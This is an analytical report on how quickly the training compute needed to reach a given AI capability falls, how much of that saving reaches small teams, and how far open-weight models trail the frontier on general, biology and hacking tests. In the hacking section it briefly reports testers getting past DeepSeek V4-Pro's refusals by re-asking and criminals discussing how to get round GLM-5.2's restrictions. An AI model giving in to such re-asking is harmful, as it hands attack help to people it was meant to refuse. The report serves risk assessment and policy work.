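Scher and Shah both turned their views into forecasts. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on September 29, 2025 and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each forecast the smallest amount of training compute that any model would have used to reach 65 by a year later.

| | Central forecast | Fall in one year | 80% range |
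|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

The forecasts can't be settled as written, because the index changed. They used version 3.0, which ended in December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Later versions replaced several of its tests with harder ones, so a score of 65 became much harder to reach. One can still ask whether a cheaper model had overtaken DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index.

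At least one probably had. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Alibaba Cloud. Artificial Analysis scored it at 32 on version 4.1.1 of its index and 19 on version 4.3. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the later scores come from two websites that copy the index, Design for Online in May 2026 and LLMBase in July. The dates indicate which version each site used.

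| Index version | In use | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | 65.9 | – |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 32.9 | 43 |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June to September 2026 | 25.4 | 32 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | – | 19 |

The Qwen model's training compute has to be guessed. If it was close to Scher's figure for the similar Qwen3-30B-A3B, 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute needed had fallen about fivefold. That is less than either of them expected, but within both ranges. The true fall may well have been larger, because the Qwen model beat DeepSeek's by a clear margin and a smaller model might have matched it.

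The fall could be as small as threefold only if the guess were badly wrong. A threefold fall would mean that the Qwen model took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At six operations per parameter per token, a model using 3 billion parameters reaches that figure only after about 70 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, two generations earlier, on 18 trillion. Shah's central forecast of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would mean about 17 trillion tokens, fewer than Qwen2.5 used. So this one model is good evidence for a rate above threefold, at least for test scores, but it can't show whether the rate was fivefold or twentyfold.

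On Epoch AI's capabilities index, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranked tenth of 142 models at its release and tied for 100th of 242 by November 2026. Its capability level had become ordinary within about a year, though many of the models that passed it were much larger.

### Years until a small cluster is enough

The catch-up rate determines how long it takes for a dangerous capability to come within reach of a small cluster. The sixteen H100 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a developer first reaches some dangerous level with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the Californian threshold. The compute needed must then fall 2,500-fold to fit the small cluster, which takes log 2,500 / log r years at a catch-up rate of r. The last column of the table below instead holds the budget fixed at the price of sixteen H100s, roughly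 $500,000 at 2025 prices, and lets the chips improve. It uses Epoch AI's figure of a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, so r becomes 1.49r.

| Yearly fall in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until the same money is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | about 17 | 9.0 |
| 2-fold | Bottom of both Ho's and Scher's ranges | 11.3 | 7.2 |
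| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20-fold | Scher's overall estimate | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted mean | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Each figure is the time until a run could start, and the run itself would take another year.

Cheaper hardware cuts the wait almost in half at the slowest rate but by only about two months at the fastest. It also matters less under a rule like MIRI's, which counts chips in H100-equivalents, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Anyone who breaks the rule, or lives where there isn't one, gets the full benefit of cheaper hardware.

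The hardware trend is also uncertain, but much less so than the catch-up rate. Gundlach compares the Google chips rented in 2019 with an H100 in 2024 and finds that a dollar bought 11 times as many operations, or about 60% more each year. But the comparison uses an H100 speed that is twice the chip's 16-bit speed. At the 16-bit speed, the gain is about 5.5-fold, or 40% a year. Byrnes uses 30%. At a tenfold catch-up rate, lowering the hardware figure from 49% to 30% adds less than two months.

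A small cluster also takes longer to catch up when the original run is larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If developers first reach the dangerous level a year later, with a run five times as large, the small cluster needs about eight months longer to catch up at the tenfold rate, and about three and a half years longer at the 1.6-fold rate.

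The short waits at the bottom of the table also depend on fast progress continuing for longer than anyone has observed at those levels. All of Scher's lines for scores of 30 and above cover less than nine months. A 2,500-fold saving is about eight times what Gundlach found for GPT-2 over seven years, even with better data included. Some recent savings, such as those from the switch to reasoning models, won't repeat, and engineering improvements will eventually reach a limit because no chip can exceed full utilization. Ho's tenfold is a reasonable single figure for planning around skills that developers can test and target, but his range of 2 to 50 gives waits from eleven years down to two.

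## How much of the saving reaches small teams

Estimates of the catch-up rate come mostly from large companies' models. A small team may get less than the average saving, because some methods help only in large training runs, some need a stronger model that somebody else has already built, and some are known only to the companies that found them.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model encodes word position, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes cut the compute needed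 by less than a factor of two. All of them together cut it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of network most used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, better data, and better ways of splitting text into tokens. At small scale, this gives a total of

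7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is about 290 times less than 22,000.

To look for the rest of the saving, they trained LSTMs and Transformers in sizes up to 29 million parameters and compared how fast each improved with more compute. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But the smaller changes made since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

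They found one other scale-dependent improvement, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Influential advice from 2020 put too little compute into data. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla corrected this by recommending that developers increase model size and data equally. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge as runs grow, so the correction saves more compute in larger runs.

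These trends imply a total gain of 3,360-fold if extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable 2023 model. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

The 2023 figure is extrapolated across about five powers of ten in compute, since a model with 29 million parameters takes about 10^17 FLOP to train at the usual ratio of twenty tokens per parameter. The total is therefore uncertain. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 6,930-fold, twice as high. The share due to the two changes varies less. It is close to 90% in the abstract, and the changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25%. However, few people have studied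 how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning training became common.

### Why an old frontier level still gets cheaper

A small team has little to gain from better methods if it always trains tiny models, but much more if it wants to match an old frontier model.

Let f(C) be the factor by which a new method cuts the compute of a run that took C FLOP with the old method, so that the new run takes C/f(C). According to Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If f is a power of C, the exponent is

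log 1.63 / log 4.1 ≈ 0.35

and a tenfold larger run raises the saving about 2.2-fold.

Suppose a new method with this exponent halves the compute needed for a run that used to take 10^20 FLOP. A team that stays near that scale needs half as much compute as before. But the saving grows 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, so if a leading company once needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some dangerous level, the saving is 2 × 2.2^5, or roughly 100-fold. Reaching that level now takes about 10^23 FLOP, which costs around $100,000 at MIRI's price. The saving depends on the size of the original run, and anyone who can pay for the reduced run gets the full saving.

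A small team with $2 million can buy on the order of 10^24 FLOP, dozens of times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable 2023 model. They found a gain of less than a hundredfold in runs of around 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, which a student could afford. That finding does not show that progress is slow for a team with a few million dollars. Such a team still gains less than a company with a thousand times its budget, so scale-dependent improvements widen the gap between the team and the frontier.

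They also make any single rate of progress hard to interpret. The same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve when measured against ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how the choice of scale affects a company's measurements of its own progress. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. Had the company run its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, the result might have matched only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the older methods, a 2.5-fold gain. The lower figure is closer to what a follower needs to know, since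 the follower wants to reach a level that the old methods reached at the old scale. Davidson, who asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, concludes that the bias from measuring at the larger scale is small if companies measure progress every few months. Over longer periods the difference can be large. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25.

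### Savings that are larger in small runs

Some improvements may help small models more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

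Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also warn that the low figure for model designs doesn't mean design work was unimportant. Much of that work made very large runs possible by keeping training stable across more chips and parameters. A small team has little use for that, but it can use the better data, which was all public in this experiment.

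The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest behind Gundlach's low estimate, has since produced a much larger jump. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined. It came two months after METR had found no clear acceleration in the contest, so that finding now looks dated, although a single record doesn't establish a trend. The method may not help in a model large enough to be dangerous. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many things that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

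### Savings borrowed from stronger models

Part of what a team saves through distillation comes from the work of whoever trained the teacher model, and the team can get only roughly as far as the best teacher it has access to. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it also kept outsiders from training on that model's answers. Distillation therefore helps a team much more in reaching a level that available models have already passed than in reaching a new level first.

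Synthetic data can involve the same dependence, to a degree that varies with what the data contain. If a strong reasoning model writes out solutions to hard problems, the smaller model learns skills that it might not have picked up from ordinary text. Training on rephrased text involves less dependence on the model that produced it. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026), the developers of the model Trinity Large used synthetic data at web scale, largely by having a model express the same information in several ways. The information was already in the original text, so the rewriting model only needs to paraphrase well.

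Developers can also pre-train a model without using other models' output. Microsoft (2026) pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text written by people. Microsoft has more money and licensed text than any small team, but Mirendil, a much smaller company, says it trained a large coding model using only public sources, without distillation or synthetic data.

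AI agents wrote more than 99% of the code for Mirendil's project, and they presumably ran on other developers' models, since this was the company's first model. This help doesn't show up in the training data or in the compute count for the final run. Any team that can pay for a capable coding model can get the same help, even if it never trains on that model's outputs.

It is unclear how much of the measured catch-up rate depends on distillation from other models. Developers rarely disclose everything they trained on, so some models that researchers count as undistilled may also have been trained on other models' outputs. This dependence gives little protection at capability levels that published models have already passed, because the teacher models already exist. It matters more for levels nobody has reached, or if a ban stopped developers from training new teacher models.

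### Methods that stay inside large companies

Large developers also keep some methods to themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction loss of 13 of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the decision to publish had taken some thought because the figures show competitors where the company stands. A company that hesitates to publish such figures is unlikely to publish the methods behind them.

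Much of the recent progress in pretraining seems to have happened out of public view. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss plotted against release dates, with the loss measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Larger runs, better data and better algorithms could all have contributed, and the curve can't separate their effects. Small teams can learn from it that such progress is possible, which may encourage them to look for the methods, but they still have to find them.

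How secrecy affects a small team's schedule depends on whether the methods eventually become public. If every new method becomes public a year after the leaders start using it, the small team waits one year longer for any given level of capability, but the cost falls as fast as before. In the earlier example of a 2,500-fold saving at a tenfold rate, the wait grows from 3.4 years to 4.4. If the leaders kept half of each year's saving private permanently, the rate for everybody else would drop to fivefold and the wait would be 4.9 years, with a longer added wait for larger savings. Methods tend to spread eventually, as Pilz and colleagues describe, so a fixed delay is more plausible for most of them, though some could stay private for a long time.

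### Two runs that cost a few thousand dollars or less

Several developers outside the largest companies published training runs in 2026. Their headline prices include different expenses, and some of their results measure only how well a model predicts text.

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project in which one person trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours, using eight rented Nvidia B200 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, the suite of tasks on which nanochat matched GPT-2's score of 0.2565. An earlier nanochat run that cost around $1,000 had scored 0.310. Part of the improvement comes from the chips, since Vergnes found that B200s did more work per dollar than the H100s used for nanochat.

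The $998 covers only the final run, not Vergnes's time in the evenings or the debugging on a home graphics card. The run is good evidence that the cost of reaching a fixed capability level keeps falling, because GPT-2 was clearly weaker and cost over 40 times as much in 2019. But the level is so low that the run provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities and none about the frontier.

*Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) provides a more demanding example, a collection of models with about two billion parameters trained on consumer RTX 5090 graphics cards. The best one cost less than $6,900 in compute and came close to matching Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, from September 2024. From the whole collection, Chen and coworkers estimate that $4,400 would be enough to match the slightly older Qwen2-1.5B. They have published the data, code and parameters, so other small teams can use the whole recipe.

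If the best Puro model used all 1.4 trillion tokens available to it, it took

6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Alibaba's model would have taken about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train if the company used all 18 trillion tokens it had for that generation. That is a nearly tenfold saving in two years, or about threefold a year. Developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient so that they will be cheap to run, which inflates the saving. But the new run needed no data-center chips, and it would have exceeded the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement requires approval.

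### Magic's fiftyfold saving

Magic says that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has been through pre-training only, with about 50 times less compute, for around $0.5 million. It compared models on text it had kept out of its own training data, using bits per byte, a version of prediction loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. It then fitted a scaling law to its own runs to estimate how much compute its recipe needs to match each rival. The saving varies widely with the type of text.

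| Text to predict | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Saving against Kimi K2 | Saving against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48-fold | 31-fold | 47-fold |
| Worked solutions to math problems | 127-fold | 58-fold | 15-fold |
| Computer science papers | 120-fold | 108-fold | 69-fold |
| Physics papers | 29-fold | 29-fold | 24-fold |
| Math papers | 21-fold | 16-fold | 22-fold |

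Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. That choice of data probably explains part of the especially large saving on computer science papers, so the factor of fifty is not a general measure of how much better the recipe is. The result is still relevant, because a team after one dangerous skill could also give less weight to other subjects.

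The measured saving also depends on which rival models Magic tested. Leading American companies don't release their base models, so Magic could test only open ones, and its results can't show how near it is to the frontier. Magic estimates that Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Using K3 for the comparison instead of K2 would reduce the saving on code from 31-fold to about 12-fold.

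The $0.5 million also covers only a run that worked. Magic trained a first small model in late 2024, but its early attempts to scale up kept failing in different ways. The final recipe combines tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. To repeat the result, a team would need the full recipe or the money and time to rediscover it.

A small team gains little by matching DeepSeek's base model, because it can download the original. Magic's second run is more important. It used ten times as much compute and got a lower loss than any open base model Magic tested, so a small team couldn't have downloaded a model that predicts as well. The run cost about $4 million, which is within a small team's budget. Magic says the same result would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

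Turning better prediction into a finished model takes further work. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. A team that matched only GPT-4o's loss would still have had to do that reinforcement learning. Pachocki nevertheless considers prediction loss the best guide to progress, arguing that later methods mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced. If that is right, Magic has shown that a few million dollars can pay for the foundation of a strong model, but the cost of the remaining work is still unknown.

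### One researcher and a lot of agents

Mirendil's figures include more of the research. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that, according to the company, one researcher working with AI agents produced its coding model Mirendil-Base in three and a half months for less than $10 million in computing resources. That sum covers the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run. The researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, while the agents wrote code, ran experiments and diagnosed failures.

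字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that Mirendil-Base has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. The researcher and agents built the training system on top of general-purpose libraries, using popular open-source projects as examples. In Mirendil's own test of predicting code from new repositories, the model had a loss of 0.222, behind Kimi K3 at 0.193 and ahead of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron. The article adds that further training usually makes a model slightly worse at pure prediction. Kimi K3 had been through such training and Mirendil-Base had not, so the real gap is probably wider than the difference in scores.

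Like Magic's result, this result is about predicting code. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that a different test is needed to find out whether the model can deliver working software fixes. Mirendil has since trained the model further to create Fern, which is meant for coding and research.

Mirendil hardly counts as a small team. It has only about 20 employees, but it had raised $200 million before the run and raised another $1 billion in November. Its founders came from Anthropic, where one of them had led work on automating AI research. They brought experience in judging which experiments are worth running, and may also have brought unpublished knowledge. The project shows that a few people with such experience can now do with $10 million what used to take a department, so it is mainly evidence about the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. It doesn't show that people without that experience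 could do the same.

Mirendil's unfinished models are more relevant to the comparison with the frontier. 字母榜 reports that in October the company had completed 19% of the training for its largest version, which is planned to have 2 to 10 trillion parameters and is meant to reach the frontier. If that succeeds, 20 people will have caught up with the leading companies, but with more than a billion dollars in backing.

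## Whether a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous

A small team that can't pay for a large training run can still download a model that a bigger developer has published. The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. This lag only determines when a capability arrives, though people often take comfort from it. With a six-month lag, open-weight models reach January's frontier in July, and with a three-month lag they reach it in April.

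Models behind the frontier can become more capable even as they fall further behind. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. On that scale, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, about 4 points below GPT-5, which came out two weeks later. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, almost 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. The gap had nearly doubled, yet Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5. Eight months after GPT-5's release, anyone could download a model of about equal ability, which would be dangerous if GPT-5 was.

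### How long the lag is

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored as well. Epoch AI does this with its own index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses one made by Artificial Analysis, which puts models from several years on a common scale.

Other estimates cover narrower abilities or smaller models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for cybersecurity. Epoch AI has also looked at models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500.

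| Models | Test | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight | Epoch AI's index | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Best open-weight | Epoch AI's index | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight | Benchmarks with public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Best open-weight | Benchmarks with private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Best open-weight | UK AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
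| Best open-weight | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index, by Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Artificial Analysis index, by Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Models for one gaming card | Four general benchmarks, by Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The difference between public and private questions is the most important one in the table. Developers may train on public questions, or on very similar ones, so their models can look closer to the frontier than they are. Private tests can make the lag look too long, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there would lower the scores.

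How far GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails GPT-5.5 depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 91.4% on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

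A model that trails the frontier in general can still lead on a single test. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored lower than both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. A developer that wants one dangerous skill can therefore reach the frontier in part of that skill, even if its model is behind overall.

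The figure also depends on when someone measures the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew by one day each day because the model hadn't changed. A better open-weight model would shorten the lag again.

Newer data are similar to the 2025 estimate for models that run on one gaming card. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which fits on such a card in compressed form, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score about ten months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

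All these estimates measure how long open-weight models took to match closed models they have already matched, so they can't include a lead that nobody has closed yet. UK AISI points out that GLM-5.2 had matched the February 2026 frontier on AISI's short tasks, but that this doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. At a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due in October or November 2026.

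### Large companies train most of these models

A short lag doesn't show that a small team could have trained the model. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Amazon and Z.ai are all large or well-funded developers. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its market value was about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. When such a company publishes a model, people who could never have produced it gain access to its capabilities.

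The compute for the final training run is a smaller obstacle than these valuations suggest. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. At MIRI's price of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, each run would cost between $4 million and $6 million. Some small teams could afford that, but the main thing they lack is the research behind the run.

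Small teams can modify a published model more easily than they can train one from scratch. In January 2025, a group led by Stanford and the University of Washington released s1-32B, which they made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 59.6% on a graduate-level science test, up from 47% for Alibaba's model. Three months earlier, the best score from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been 60%. The university group brought a model close to a recent frontier score on this test, but Alibaba had already done the expensive original training.

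How far published models lag behind the frontier is the right measure of what a small team can do with AI, but not of what it can train without help. The distinction would matter a great deal if governments stopped companies from publishing new models, because small teams would then have only the existing models and whatever they could train themselves.

### One dangerous level over time

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires these safeguards when the company can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, make or use such weapons.

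Opus 4 seems to have been the first model that a leading developer released with safeguards against that danger because it couldn't rule the danger out. The evidence was limited. According to Anthropic's full report, Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of its safeguards as "precautionary and provisional".

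Open-weight models caught up with Opus 4 in general ability within about two months. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, and the updated R1 that DeepSeek published six days after Opus 4's release scores 142.2. Qwen3-235B passed Opus 4 on July 25. By February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's warning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had passed it too, and that model can run on a gaming card. These differences are small compared with the index's margins of error, and a model can gain points for coding or mathematics without learning any virology.

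Biology tests give a later date. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the tasks. Both closed models came out eleven months after Opus 4. Unless Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got worse at biology in between, an open-weight model had passed Opus 4 by June 2026 at the latest, just under thirteen months after Opus 4's release.

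Models may have become dangerous much earlier. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes conversations with three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judges that they already gave accurate instructions. Many experts think that making a biological weapon takes practical skill that nobody can learn from text. The paper disputes this, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If it is right, an open-weight model had become dangerous about ten months before Anthropic's warning, and the precautions for Opus 4 came too late to contain that level of capability.

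Estimates of when open-weight models reached the level of Opus 4, or a comparable danger, range from ten months before its release to thirteen months after it. They vary this much because there is no agreed test for that level. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

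The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring practical help. Its 322 questions cover laboratory work with viruses, especially troubleshooting failed experiments. SecureBio, which runs the test, found that a version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. An open-weight model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 would therefore be near or above the level of many specialists on written questions.

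It is less clear whether this is enough to help a novice. In trials with earlier models, novices who used AI gained a lot on written tests but only a little in the laboratory, partly because they couldn't use the equipment or tell when an answer was wrong. SecureBio thought that GPT-5.5's cautious answers would limit its help to novices, but that the model might still help experienced people plan their research. An open-weight model offers less of this protection because users can remove its tendency to refuse.

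Anthropic protected Opus 4 with software that checks questions and answers for weapons-related content, and with more than 100 security controls against theft of its parameters. These safeguards don't apply to an equally capable model that another developer publishes, so they delay wide access to the capability at most until someone does so.

### What trailing models can do to computer systems

Hacking tests show that a model can be far behind the frontier and still cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The test included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, according to TechInformed.

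The Decoder reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 took full control in any of 41 tasks that involved attacking the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, while the leading American models did so in 20. Even so, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulated networks in that assessment had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so it provides little evidence about well-protected companies. Small companies without security teams are more like the simulation, and a better model doesn't protect them if they don't use it.

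Trailing models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI put the cost of one long attempt on its simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress than the others, but an attacker looking for any vulnerable target can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, the testers asked again.

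Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within ten days of GLM-5.2's release, criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its restrictions. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning the same week. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep strong hacking models from people who would misuse them.

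Forum posts show that criminals are interested, but not how much damage they have done. The damage depends largely on ordinary precautions. UK AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organizations to invest in basic security and in defenses that use AI. Basic security includes installing updates promptly, limiting who can access what and keeping backups. An organization that neglects these things is exposed even to a model well behind the frontier, because a cheap model that checks every way in will find the ones left unprotected.

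### When a stronger model helps the defender

The best evidence for the argument that leading developers can use their lead to protect everyone else comes from software. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth as many highly severe flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users, and an attacker with a weaker model could no longer exploit those flaws in an updated browser.

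Firefox also provides the best counterexample. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Finding an unknown flaw may take a frontier model, but a published fix shows where the flaw is, and a model six or seven months behind could then build the attack. The stronger model's discovery therefore helps attackers during the days between the fix's publication and its delivery to users.

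Whether the frontier's lead protects anyone depends on two delays. Let L be the lag of the attackers' models, and let M be the time between a frontier model making a defense possible and people having that defense in place. At time t, the attackers have the capability that the frontier had at t − L, while the defenses reflect the frontier at t − M. The defenders stay ahead if

M < L

At a lag of four to seven months, a browser that updates itself can easily meet this condition, except in the short period after Mozilla publishes a fix. A hospital with old equipment that it can't take offline may need years. For the hospital, only the attackers' absolute capability matters, not the frontier model's. The condition also understates how hard the defenders' task is, because they have to fix every serious flaw while an attacker needs to find only one.

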